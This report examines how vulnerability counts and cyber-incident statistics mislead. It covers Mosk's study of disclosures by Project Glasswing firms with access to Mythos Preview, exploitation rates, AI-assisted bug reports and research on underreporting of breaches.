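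Changes in cataloguing can look like changes in security. Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the number of exploited flaws rose sharply from 2024, after three security companies began issuing CVE numbers for WordPress plugins on a large scale. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agents on the Patch Path* that GitHub's advisory database has a spike around June 2022 because GitHub imported years of old entries.

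The National Vulnerability Database adds product details, weakness types and severity scores to CVE records, often after a delay. Bellani and Brown (2026), in *Key Vulnerability Trends in 2026*, mention cutbacks to this work at NIST, the US agency that runs the database. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured the delay for a group of large vendors. On 10 September, 71% of these vendors' recent records had product details, and by 28 October 93% did. A researcher who used those details to match flaws to vendors would have seen an apparent rise in flaws because NIST was filling in missing details.

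Even the total number of CVE records differs between trackers. VulnCheck counted 100,222 for 2026 on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Either figure is about double the 48,150 that CVE.ICU counted for all of 2025. The pace was still rising in October, when the US database added nearly 17,500 entries, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026).

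AI is probably the main cause of this growth, but not the only one. In mid-2026, forecasters expected about 66,000 records for the year, 46% more than they had originally forecast. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported that the forecasters attributed the surge to wider cataloguing as well as AI. The growth has also been very uneven. By May, disclosures for Chrome were up 563% for the year to date, compared with 181% for VMware and 170% for Apache, according to Cyber Daily (2026).

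Public records are especially poor at showing which flaws AI found. Only 43% of the CVE records Mosk studied credited anyone with the discovery, and he raised the share to 73% by searching vendors' advisories, code changes and other sources. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that public data undercounts AI's discoveries, partly because CVE records have no standard tag for them. Cloud providers also often repair flaws that AI finds on their own servers without requesting a CVE number.

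### Firms with and without access to Mythos Preview

Mosk treated the launch of Project Glasswing as a natural experiment, because Anthropic's terms barred Chinese and Russian firms from all its models, including Mythos Preview. He collected the 176,384 CVE records published from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 flaws in Chinese products that appear only in China's national database. He counted Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, as the firms with access. He compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK.

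The average firm with access disclosed about 29 vulnerabilities a month in the six months before the launch and about 116 a month afterwards, four times as many. This comparison alone would be misleading, because some of the growth might have happened without the model as other AI tools improved and more people looked for flaws. That share can be estimated with difference-in-differences, which uses a second group for comparison, in this case the Chinese firms. Their total disclosures rose by 23% over the same period, from 157 to 193 a month. If disclosures by the firms with access would also have grown by 23% without the model, the average firm would have disclosed about 36 a month. The actual average of 116 is about 3.2 times that.

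Mosk's main estimate is lower because it gives every firm equal weight, whereas Microsoft and Google dominate these averages. He fitted the following equation to N, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed for a firm in a month:

log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + general level that month + β × access

Access is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The first term controls for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the second controls for anything that affects all firms equally in a given month. Adding 1 to N keeps the logarithm defined when a firm discloses nothing. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm per month.

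The size of the effect depends a great deal on the comparison. This table converts several of Mosk's estimates into percentages.

| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms, each firm weighted equally | +119% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | +119% |
| Chinese firms, with more weight on large firms | +211% |
| Chinese firms, separating out the release of Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
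| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May | +40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% |

The last row checks the method on a case where nothing happened, and the estimated effect is almost zero, as it should be. Growth in the two groups also did not differ significantly in the months before the partners got the model. Adding Russian firms changed very little, because the nine in the sample contributed only ten vulnerabilities.

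Chinese firms were also barred from Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect starting that month, the rise linked to Mythos Preview fell to 63%, on top of a 57% rise linked to February. Better AI tools in general may therefore explain part of the headline figure.

The increase is smallest in the comparison with large non-Chinese firms, and its statistical significance is borderline. Mosk ended this comparison in May because some of those firms may have joined Project Glasswing in June. Their later records varied widely. The monthly count for Oracle, which was not a launch partner, rose from about 28 vulnerabilities before the launch to 719 between June and September, while the count for the security company Fortinet fell from 16 to eight. Mosk could not tell which of these firms had the model by then.

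The Chinese group has a different weakness. Five firms account for about two-thirds of its vulnerabilities, and two of them, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. VulDB, an independent database, issued 44% of the group's CVE numbers on behalf of researchers, so the group's total depends heavily on how many reports VulDB processes. VulDB issued 172 numbers for Chinese products in April but only 18 in July, before recovering in August. Such a dip makes the firms with access look more productive by comparison.

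### Whether disclosure habits changed

Since 2021, Chinese law has required vendors to report flaws to the government within two days and forbidden researchers to publish details before a fix exists. If the authorities had tightened these rules after the launch, Chinese disclosures would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, and Mosk's estimate would be too high. To check for this, he examined how Chinese flaws became public, who found them and how long publication took.

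Mosk found little sign of a restriction. Chinese vendors published 62 flaws a month after the launch, up from 46 before it. The share issued by independent bodies, which don't need the vendor's cooperation, was 63% before and 61% after. The number of outside researchers credited on Chinese flaws rose from 50 to 57 a month, although tighter rules should have discouraged them. Mosk considers his evidence on timing weak, and he acknowledges that no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

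The firms with access may also have changed how they disclose flaws. A vendor that used to fix its own discoveries silently, and now gives them CVE numbers, would disclose more flaws without finding more. Mosk tested whether the firms were releasing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the flaws were new. But a vendor may reserve the number only when its fix is ready, so an old flaw could also show a short gap. The test also cannot detect a change in the share of internal discoveries that get a number.

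The credits offer some evidence that the firms did find more vulnerabilities. Their own security teams found about four of the disclosed vulnerabilities per firm per month before the launch and 32 afterwards. But outsiders' discoveries accounted for more of the total increase, rising from 18 to 54, although most outsiders probably didn't have Mythos Preview. Who found the rest is unknown. Disclosures with a high potential impact rose about two and a half times, so the extra ones were not mostly minor.

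### Repair times and outside researchers

Faster discovery could have overwhelmed the people who write fixes. Mosk tested this with 658 flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it told the vendor about each flaw and publishes an advisory once a fix is available. Relative to other vendors, the firms with access took no longer to repair these flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to their users, also kept pace, with a median delay of one day.

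These figures cover only fixed and disclosed flaws, so they could look healthy while a large backlog of undisclosed flaws built up. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across 13 firms, at all levels of severity. At that rate, disclosing the ten thousand severe flaws that Anthropic and its partners announced in May would take nearly two years. The partners include firms outside Mosk's group, but the gap is still large. He concludes that a shortage of people to write fixes may be delaying disclosure of the remaining flaws.

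Researchers also changed where they looked. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams outside the firms with access who had been credited with vulnerabilities in 2024. Those who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch than researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code, and were as likely as before to report something in a given month. They seem to have moved to software where they did not have to compete with a vendor's own AI search.

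The shift was small in absolute terms. Even researchers who had done most of their work on these firms' code reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years. Some of the decline may also have begun before the launch. But if researchers do move this way, another vendor's count could rise because its software has attracted more attention, even if that software is no worse than before.

### More searching or better models

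Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted high- and critical-severity CVE records from 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Oracle and Mozilla. In early July, it reported that June's total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In a later update, it put June at about 1,550 and July at about 2,500. June's total was then a little over three times the earlier peak, mainly because that peak had risen from roughly 440 to 490 as people scored and amended old entries.

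A surge like this doesn't prove that the new model is better at finding flaws. As Epoch AI points out in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on using them to search. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing attacks, but is less sure how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

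This affects Mosk's result too. The firms with access received the model and the credits, and faced a strong public expectation that they would use both. His method measures the combined effect of all three. It shows that the programme led to more disclosures, but it would not support a company's claim that one model finds twice as many flaws as another.

### Exploited flaws and the growing denominator

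Mosk dated attacks using the lists of exploited vulnerabilities that CISA and VulnCheck keep. He included only vulnerabilities that had been public for the whole measurement period, because newer ones would otherwise look safer due to attackers having had less time to exploit them. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change detectably relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms.

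The share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws. In both periods, about 6.5 of the flaws they disclosed each month were exploited within three months. If 13 firms disclose 29 flaws each per month, the total is about 380, and 6.5 is 1.7% of that. If they disclose another 470 a month and attackers use none of them, the total rises to 850 and the share falls to 0.8%, but customers still face the same 6.5 exploited flaws.

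Mosk defines zero-day attacks as those that began by the day the vendor disclosed the flaw. The share of flaws attacked this early fell by about 70%. Vendors often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas they find other flaws by scanning code. Adding a large number of scanned flaws therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that defenders had begun to find flaws before attackers did.

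If defenders were finding vulnerabilities before attackers, the number of zero-days should also fall, but it stayed at about four a month. The number may still fall, because attackers probably had most of the zero-days they used in this period ready before the launch. With so few cases, even a large drop would be hard to detect within six months.

Mosk calls the decline in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established". In his main comparison, only eight of the Chinese firms' vulnerabilities were exploited within three months of disclosure, and attacks on Chinese products usually take much longer to become known. His counts rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall. Attackers may also use the extra flaws later. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public attack code rose by about two-thirds,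 roughly in line with the rise in disclosures.

Across all vendors combined, exploitation seems to have increased. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit, showing that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year while additions to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities rose 37%. Additions to the list therefore fell by about a third as a share of published vulnerabilities, even though defenders had more exploited flaws to deal with.

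A stable share of exploited flaws can also be misleading, because it can hide a rise in their number. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its own exploited list, or about 83 a month. By mid-November it had added 1,363, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), which implies more than 190 a month since July. VulnCheck described the exploited share as steady at about 1.4%. If it counted both periods the same way, the number of flaws added each month more than doubled, but so did the number of CVE records.

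Google's researchers also found an increase in a narrower category, exploited vulnerabilities. They recorded 141 from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were recorded as exploited. The researchers noted in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that with so few cases, one attack campaign or a vendor's release schedule can noticeably change a month's figure.

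### Whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds

Garrity combined his list of Anthropic's discoveries with a dataset from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery in the combined data. He noted that this was close to the overall rate of 1.4% and saw no sign that AI-found flaws were more likely to be exploited than others.

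The two rates measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of the AI-found flaws that have been exploited so far. The 1.4% is the number of flaws added to the exploited list in six months, including many disclosed years ago, divided by the number of CVE records published in those months. Garrity's figures imply about 35,000 new records in that time, of which roughly 200, or 0.6%, were exploited within 31 days. Compared with that 0.6%, the AI-found flaws look more likely than average to be exploited, though some of them had been public for longer than 31 days. The 1.3% also rests on only 14 cases, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

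Google's researchers found that half of the flaws they thought AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. They thought this difference largely reflected which targets people chose, since many research programmes direct AI at important infrastructure. Both studies also depend on someone having disclosed that AI was involved.

Microsoft's monthly releases show how quickly the total number of vulnerabilities, the denominator in an exploitation rate, can grow. Talos counted about 100 a month before June. The Next Web (2026) reported July's 622 as a record, but Talos counted 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers were already using three of September's flaws and one of October's when Microsoft released the fixes. According to analyses that Hackaday cited, Microsoft had passed 4,000 CVE records for the year by the October release, while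 CISA had added 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities to its exploited list.

Dividing 26 by 4,000 gives 0.65%, which is too low to use as an estimate of long-term risk. Nearly 60% of the 4,000 came from September and October, so attackers had only weeks to use most of them. Some of the 26 may also be older flaws.

### AI in bug reports and fixes

CVE records mostly cover flaws that somebody has accepted as real, so they show little about how often AI-generated reports are wrong. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Copilot or Culprit?*, using 120,918 bug reports opened between January 2024 and September 2026. The reports came from the Linux kernel and 100 randomly chosen popular projects on GitHub, and they covered ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. A language model classified the reports, a second model repeated the work, and human reviewers examined the disagreements.

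The share of reports with known or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could identify AI use only from what people wrote in the discussions. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the share judged valid also rose, by nearly five percentage points a quarter.

Reports were more likely to be valid when people had used AI to reproduce the bug or diagnose the problem. Using AI to reproduce the bug was associated with 2.25 times the odds of a valid report, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to 69%. Using it for diagnosis was associated with 1.42 times the odds, while using it to write the report had no clear association with validity. These are correlations, and people who take the trouble to reproduce a bug may be more careful in other ways. AI-generated demonstrations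 of bugs still needed checking, since maintainers rejected 24% of them, compared with 5% of other demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs, following their own advice on verification. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not yet ruled on the other 14. That is an acceptance rate of 70% across all reports, or 95% across those with a verdict. A company could truthfully publish either figure, so readers need to know how it treated the undecided reports. In the researchers' wider dataset, maintainers had confirmed about 26% of reports.

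Segal and colleagues studied AI's part in repairing vulnerabilities. They collected 35,774 security advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026 and searched the linked code changes for signs of AI coding agents. They found signs for 469 advisories, of which 200 were high severity and 49 critical. In 448 cases the code change credited an agent directly. The rest had weaker evidence, such as an instruction file for agents in the project. The real number is probably larger because many developers use AI without recording it.

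GitHub reviewed the advisories with AI-linked fixes after an average of 22 days, compared with 19 days for others published in the same months, a difference that may be due to chance. The study didn't test whether the fixes worked. Because it started from reviewed advisories, it also can't show how many AI-generated reports GitHub or the maintainers rejected.

### What the records can confirm

Public records support the broad claim that large vendors using AI are disclosing many more real flaws, and they match some company figures. For example, Mosk's count for Google rose from 70 vulnerabilities per month before the launch to 671 per month between June and September, which fits the company's record number of Chrome fixes. Outsiders can check the dates, products and severity ratings behind such a rise without relying on the company's summary.

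Public records are much less useful for checking totals. The 13 firms Mosk examined disclosed about 9,000 vulnerabilities from April to September, found by anyone using any method. Even if Mythos Preview had found all of them, they would account for only 7% of the 129,000 that Anthropic's partners reported for April to July. Records from other partners would add some. Vendors such as Mozilla also group several bugs under one number, so they have fixed more than their records suggest. Most of the 129,000 would still be missing from public records, which cannot show whether these are unpublished flaws, silent fixes, duplicates or mistakes.

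Some companies hardly appear in the records. Mosk found no vulnerabilities attributed to JPMorganChase, a launch partner, before or after the launch. The bank's public record would look the same whether Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in its internal systems or none.

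## What cyber incident statistics have taught about underreporting

Companies that suffer cyberattacks can often keep quiet about them, so researchers who study attacks have long faced the same difficulty as readers of vulnerability counts. They have surveyed victims, tracked share prices, and searched press reports and court records. More recently, governments have passed laws that require companies to report attacks. Each source misses some attacks, but the gaps differ, and researchers understand some of them fairly well.

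### Surveys of losses

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examined the surveys behind most estimates of cybercrime losses and concluded that nobody should trust them. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people in a country of 200 million how much they lost to online fraud last year. Twenty people lost $500 each and the rest lost nothing, so the sample lost $10,000. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, which gives a national loss of $2 billion. If one of the others had instead claimed a $50,000 loss, the estimate would be $12 billion, with five-sixths of it coming from a single unchecked answer.

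Mistakes in such a survey do not cancel out, because respondents can overstate a loss by any amount but cannot report one below zero. A victim who forgets a $500 loss, for example, lowers the national estimate by $100 million and cannot lower it any further.

Even honest answers give unstable results when a few victims bear most of the losses. Florêncio and Herley described such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the worst-hit fraction P of victims bears a share W of the total:

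W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The closer α is to 2, the more concentrated the losses. At α = 2.32, which roughly matches household wealth in the United States, the top 5% account for 48% of the total. If a survey of 1,000 people finds 20 victims, the top 5% of them is one person, and about half the estimate depends on whether that person was in the sample. Cybercrime losses can be more concentrated than wealth. Among complaints to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median was $575. Similarly, in a large survey of German businesses by von Skarczinski, Dreißigacker and Teuteberg, most firms lost little and a few lost a great deal.

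In its 2006 identity theft survey, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) discarded two of about 5,000 answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it contradicted the record. Keeping them would have raised the estimated losses from $15.6 billion to $52.9 billion. The survey would then have seemed to agree with those for 2004 and 2008, which estimated losses of $47 billion and $54 billion.

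Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer. When victims are rare, the survey's estimate is roughly

true victim rate × (victims' response rate ÷ other people's response rate)

Surveys overstate the victim rate when victims are more likely than others to respond. If 2% of people are victims, and half of them respond compared with 10% of everyone else, a survey sent to 100,000 people will get answers from 1,000 victims and 9,800 others, giving a victim rate of 9.3%. Florêncio and Herley suspected this bias in a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, which found a victim rate ten times that of estimates made without surveys. They advised readers to discard any loss estimate published without its median or some other measure of concentration.

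Shostack (2011), in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, largely agreed but defended a small exception for some kinds of survey. A survey that asks only whether something happened is much less fragile than one that asks how much it cost. In a sample of 1,000, one false answer to a yes-or-no question changes the result by 0.1 percentage points, no matter how much the respondent exaggerates.

The best-known results of the UK government's survey are of this simpler type. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office surveyed businesses, charities and educational institutions between August and December 2025 for DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). DSIT published the questionnaires in a technical report, so readers can see the exact questions. The Office for Statistics Regulation, an independent regulator, also checks the survey against a code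 of practice, most recently in *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), but no such body reviews companies' vulnerability counts.

ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that the latest survey found a ransomware attack rate of 1%, down from 3% in each of the previous two years. When an event is this rare, a few wrong answers can distort the results of yes-or-no questions too. If another 1% of respondents wrongly said yes, the rate would double.

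The survey also misses attacks that nobody noticed. In the previous edition, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, down from 50% a year earlier. TechRound reported that officials attributed the fall to fewer small firms reporting phishing attempts. The figure would fall whether those firms received fewer phishing emails or only noticed fewer.

### Share prices and withheld attacks

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, sorted 276 attacks on 156 US listed companies between 2010 and 2015 by how investors found out about them. They counted an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. Some of these attacks came to light because customers noticed stolen data or the hackers published it.

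| How investors found out | Attacks | Share-price change around the news | Change over the following month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed the attack | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| An outsider revealed an attack the company had withheld | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| An outsider revealed it and the company called it immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

The changes in company value are measured relative to the whole stock market, and only those for withheld attacks differ clearly from zero. A company worth $10 billion would lose $72 million in the month for a disclosed attack and $356 million for a withheld one. When companies had stayed silent for at least 14 days, the average monthly fall was 4.83%. The withheld attacks were also somewhat more severe, scoring 4.92 out of 10, compared with 4.32 for disclosed attacks, on an index based on the type and number of stolen records.

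Amir and colleagues then used Dye's disclosure model to work out when managers own up. Investors who suspect a hidden attack have already marked the shares down a little. A manager is indifferent between silence and disclosure when

loss from disclosing = probability investors assign to a hidden attack × average loss from hidden attacks

The researchers used the 3.56% fall as the average loss from hidden attacks. They assumed that losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the loss at the point of indifference. That makes the loss at that point twice the 0.72% average, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives 40%. On these assumptions, managers disclose an attack only once investors think there is at least a 40% chance that one has happened.

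The study does not estimate the share of attacks that companies conceal, though this figure is easily mistaken for it. The 17% of sampled attacks that companies had withheld is not an estimate of that share either, because the sample excludes attacks that never came to light.

The sample includes only the hidden attacks that outsiders discovered. Banks are more likely to notice the theft of 40 million card numbers than of 4,000, so the attacks that stayed hidden may have been milder. Some of the price gap could therefore appear even if companies chose at random which attacks to withhold. Investors may have punished the concealment as well as the attack, although Amir and colleagues found similar results after allowing for this.

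On average, 9.9 financial analysts followed companies that withheld information about cyberattacks, compared with 14.1 for companies that disclosed them. The companies that withheld information had also reported more weaknesses in their accounting controls. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) says that companies usually justify silence by calling the attack immaterial, but that the true reason is probably fear of lawsuits.

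If companies hide the worse attacks, studies based only on disclosed ones will underestimate the damage. Earlier share-price studies mostly used disclosed attacks, and several found almost no effect. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) also covers only incidents that became public, but it found lasting falls in share value after incidents reported between 2022 and 2024 by companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares.

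### What incident databases record

*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) examined whether data breaches were getting worse, as security companies kept announcing. It analysed 2,253 publicised US breaches between 2005 and September 2015, listed by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit. Neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had increased over the decade, and the same was true of breaches that exposed at least 500,000 records.

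Breach sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that extremely large breaches are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records, while a 2015 attack on the health insurer Anthem exposed 80 million. If 200 breaches in a year expose 3,000 records each, the total is 600,000. One more breach the size of Anthem's would increase the number of breaches by only 0.5% but raise the total number of records exposed to 80.6 million, about 134 times as many.

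The security company Symantec reported that breaches rose 62% from 2012 to 2013 and that exposed records rose 493%. The second figure fell to 282% after a breach first put at 200 million records turned out to involve 3.1 million. To see how often such jumps would occur by chance, Edwards and colleagues simulated thousands of decades in which the underlying risk never changed. The number of breaches rose by 62% in 14.0% of year-to-year changes, and the number of records rose by 282% in 17.6%. Jumps this large would therefore be fairly common even if the underlying risk stayed the same.

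The list contains only breaches that became public, so a steady count could also mean that breaches were rising while companies disclosed a smaller share of them. Edwards and colleagues cited surveys in which security staff estimated that 60% to 89% of incidents go unreported, but could not confirm either figure. They saw no obvious reason why unreported breaches should differ in size from reported ones. Amir and colleagues' results, published two years later, suggest a reason, because companies seem less likely to disclose the more severe attacks.

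A different database showed a rise over some of the same years. *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), from the think tank RAND, summarised a study by its researcher Sasha Romanosky of 12,000 incidents compiled by Advisen, which supplies data to insurers. Reported security incidents rose from 64 in 2012 to nearly 250 in 2014. In NetDiligence's *Data Breach Costs* (2015), Romanosky said that data breaches were also increasing, but more and more slowly. His category of security incidents included stolen intellectual property and disrupted services, which a list of exposed personal records would mostly omit.

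Advisen's database, now owned by the company Zywave, is limited to incidents that leave a paper trail. According to the Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), the database's staff draw on breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom of information requests. Romanosky found the largest numbers of reported hacks in finance, health care and government. US banks and hospitals have special duties to report breaches, and government bodies have to answer information requests, so these sectors could have more reported hacks without suffering more attacks than others.

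Small incidents are much less likely to leave a public record. Romanosky put the typical cost of a breach at about $200,000, and most breaches cost the company less than 0.4% of its annual revenue. A listed company would seldom mention a loss of that size to investors, and a small private firm might have nobody to report it to.

Investigators see some cases that never become public. Verizon's annual breach report draws on the company's own paid investigations and on cases from other organisations. The 2015 edition had 70 such contributors, according to Amir and colleagues. This is not a random sample of attacks either, because a case is included only if the victim notices the attack and calls in one of the contributors, and the contributor then shares the file.

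Suppose there are 100 ransomware attacks and 100 quiet data thefts, and that victims call an investigator for 60 of the ransomware attacks and five of the thefts. Ransomware will make up 92% of the investigators' cases but only half of the attacks. If a firm that specialises in ransomware starts contributing cases the next year, ransomware's share will rise even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change. A report based on these cases is very useful for learning how attackers get in, but much less useful for estimating how common each kind of attack is.

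### Laws that require reports

Compulsory reporting removes some of the company's discretion, but every law defines which events count.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach notification laws | Organisations that hold residents' personal data | Unauthorised access to certain personal data | Varies by state | In all 50 states since 2018 |
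| Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K | US listed companies | A material incident | Four business days after the company judges it material | Since December 2023 |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Operators of US critical infrastructure | A substantial incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a payment | Once CISA's final rule takes effect |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | A significant incident | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Since October 2024, where national law is in place |
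| EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | An exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Since 11 September 2026 |

The US state laws exist to warn people whose data has leaked, so they usually do not cover an attack that stops a factory for a week without exposing personal data. The laws seem to affect managers' behaviour, though. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade shares on their knowledge of an undisclosed attack when the duty to report it depended more on their own judgement, and were less likely to do so when state law clearly required the company to report it.

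Item 1.05, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), leaves the most important judgement, whether an incident is material, to the company. The company has four business days to report the incident after making that decision, however long ago the attack happened, though it may not delay the decision unreasonably. At first, some companies also used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not judged material. In May 2024, an SEC official asked them to report such incidents under a different item. The number of Item 1.05 filings could therefore have fallen after that month without any change in attacks.

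Some evidence suggests that companies played down attacks under the earlier rules. In October 2024, the SEC fined four technology companies a total of nearly $7 million for misleading investors about intrusions linked to the 2020 compromise of SolarWinds' software. These cases cover only intrusions the SEC learned of, so they do not show how many other companies misled investors.

CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, would cover many incidents that involve neither personal data nor listed companies. CISA proposed detailed rules in 2024, missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing them and set a new target of May 2026. Companies do not have to report under the act until the final rule takes effect. The reports will be confidential, but the act requires CISA to publish anonymised findings from them.

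NIS2 defines a significant incident as one that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so. As late countries catch up, their organisations will start sending reports, and the EU total will rise even if the number of attacks does not.

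The Cyber Resilience Act is the most relevant of these laws to vulnerability counts. It requires manufacturers to report a flaw only when they have reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. Attackers use so few known flaws that the duty will cover only a tiny part of what companies find. China's law is much broader because it also covers flaws that nobody has exploited. Reports under the European act go to national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the public will not see most of them directly. Less than three months after the duty began, it was too early to judge how well manufacturers were complying.

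### Whether attacks or reports have risen

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month. Japan has required companies to report such breaches since 2022, so the start of compulsory reporting does not explain the rise. But companies may have become better at noticing breaches or more willing to admit them.

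The number of reports can be written as

reports = breaches × share noticed and reported

Companies cannot report more than 100% of breaches, which limits how much of a rise better reporting can explain. If companies had been reporting 40% of breaches in the spring, better reporting could multiply the count by at most 2.5, and breaches must have roughly tripled. If they had been reporting only 11%, it could multiply the count by nine and explain the whole rise. Both shares come from unconfirmed surveys that Edwards and colleagues cited, and those surveys did not cover Japan in 2026. The answer depends heavily on the share of breaches reported, which nobody has measured well.

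A regulator could narrow this range by looking at breaches that are hard to hide, such as those exposing the data of more than 100,000 people. If these also rose eightfold, attacks have probably increased. If the growth is mostly in small breaches, companies may just be reporting cases they used to ignore. Insurance claims offer another check, because a company that doesn't disclose a breach publicly may still file a claim for it.

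It would also help to count attacks separately from victims, because one attack on a supplier that holds data for 300 companies can produce 300 reports. Sixteen days is short enough for one or two such cases to dominate the total. But some breaches from those days will have reached the regulator later, which makes the early count too low.

### What carries over to vulnerability counts

Florêncio and Herley's criticism applies to the 129,000 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's partners reported in a survey. The company thought the true total was at least five times as high. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 50 partners answered, and that nine had found 1,000 vulnerabilities each and one had found 120,000. Multiplying the total by five would give 645,000. But if the other 40 partners resembled the median respondent, they would add only 40,000, for a total of 169,000. Publishing the actual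 median would let readers see which method comes closer to the truth.

Amir and colleagues found that companies with fewer analysts watching them disclosed less, which suggests that it matters who else could have found out. Companies may likewise disclose a smaller share of the flaws in their internal systems than of those in open-source code, which any researcher can search. Exploited vulnerabilities resemble the very large breaches in the Japanese example, because an attack can expose a flaw whether or not the vendor wants to publish it. The number of exploited vulnerabilities is therefore a better guide to changes in danger than the total number of findings, although it is much smaller.

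The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* recommends that policymakers focus on harm, such as financial losses and disrupted services, instead of the number of vulnerabilities discovered. This would avoid rewarding companies for filing more reports, but the Atlantic Council acknowledges that underreporting and hidden costs make harm difficult to measure too.

The comparison with incidents has other limits. An attack involves someone outside the company, and customers, banks or the hackers themselves may reveal it. That is how Amir and colleagues could identify 47 attacks that companies had withheld. If a company finds a flaw and tells nobody, there may be no victim and no outside witness.

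The number of findings also depends on effort far more than the number of incidents does. A company will learn of a ransomware attack without looking, because its files are locked, but a company that never searches for flaws may have none to report. In a talk transcribed by the FTC (2016), Jens Grossklags of Penn State University described a study of two platforms through which outside researchers report flaws in websites. On HackerOne, where companies invite the reports, an extra $100 in the average reward was associated with about three more reported vulnerabilities. Reports often surged when a company opened its programme, as researchers sent in flaws they had saved up or began searching seriously.

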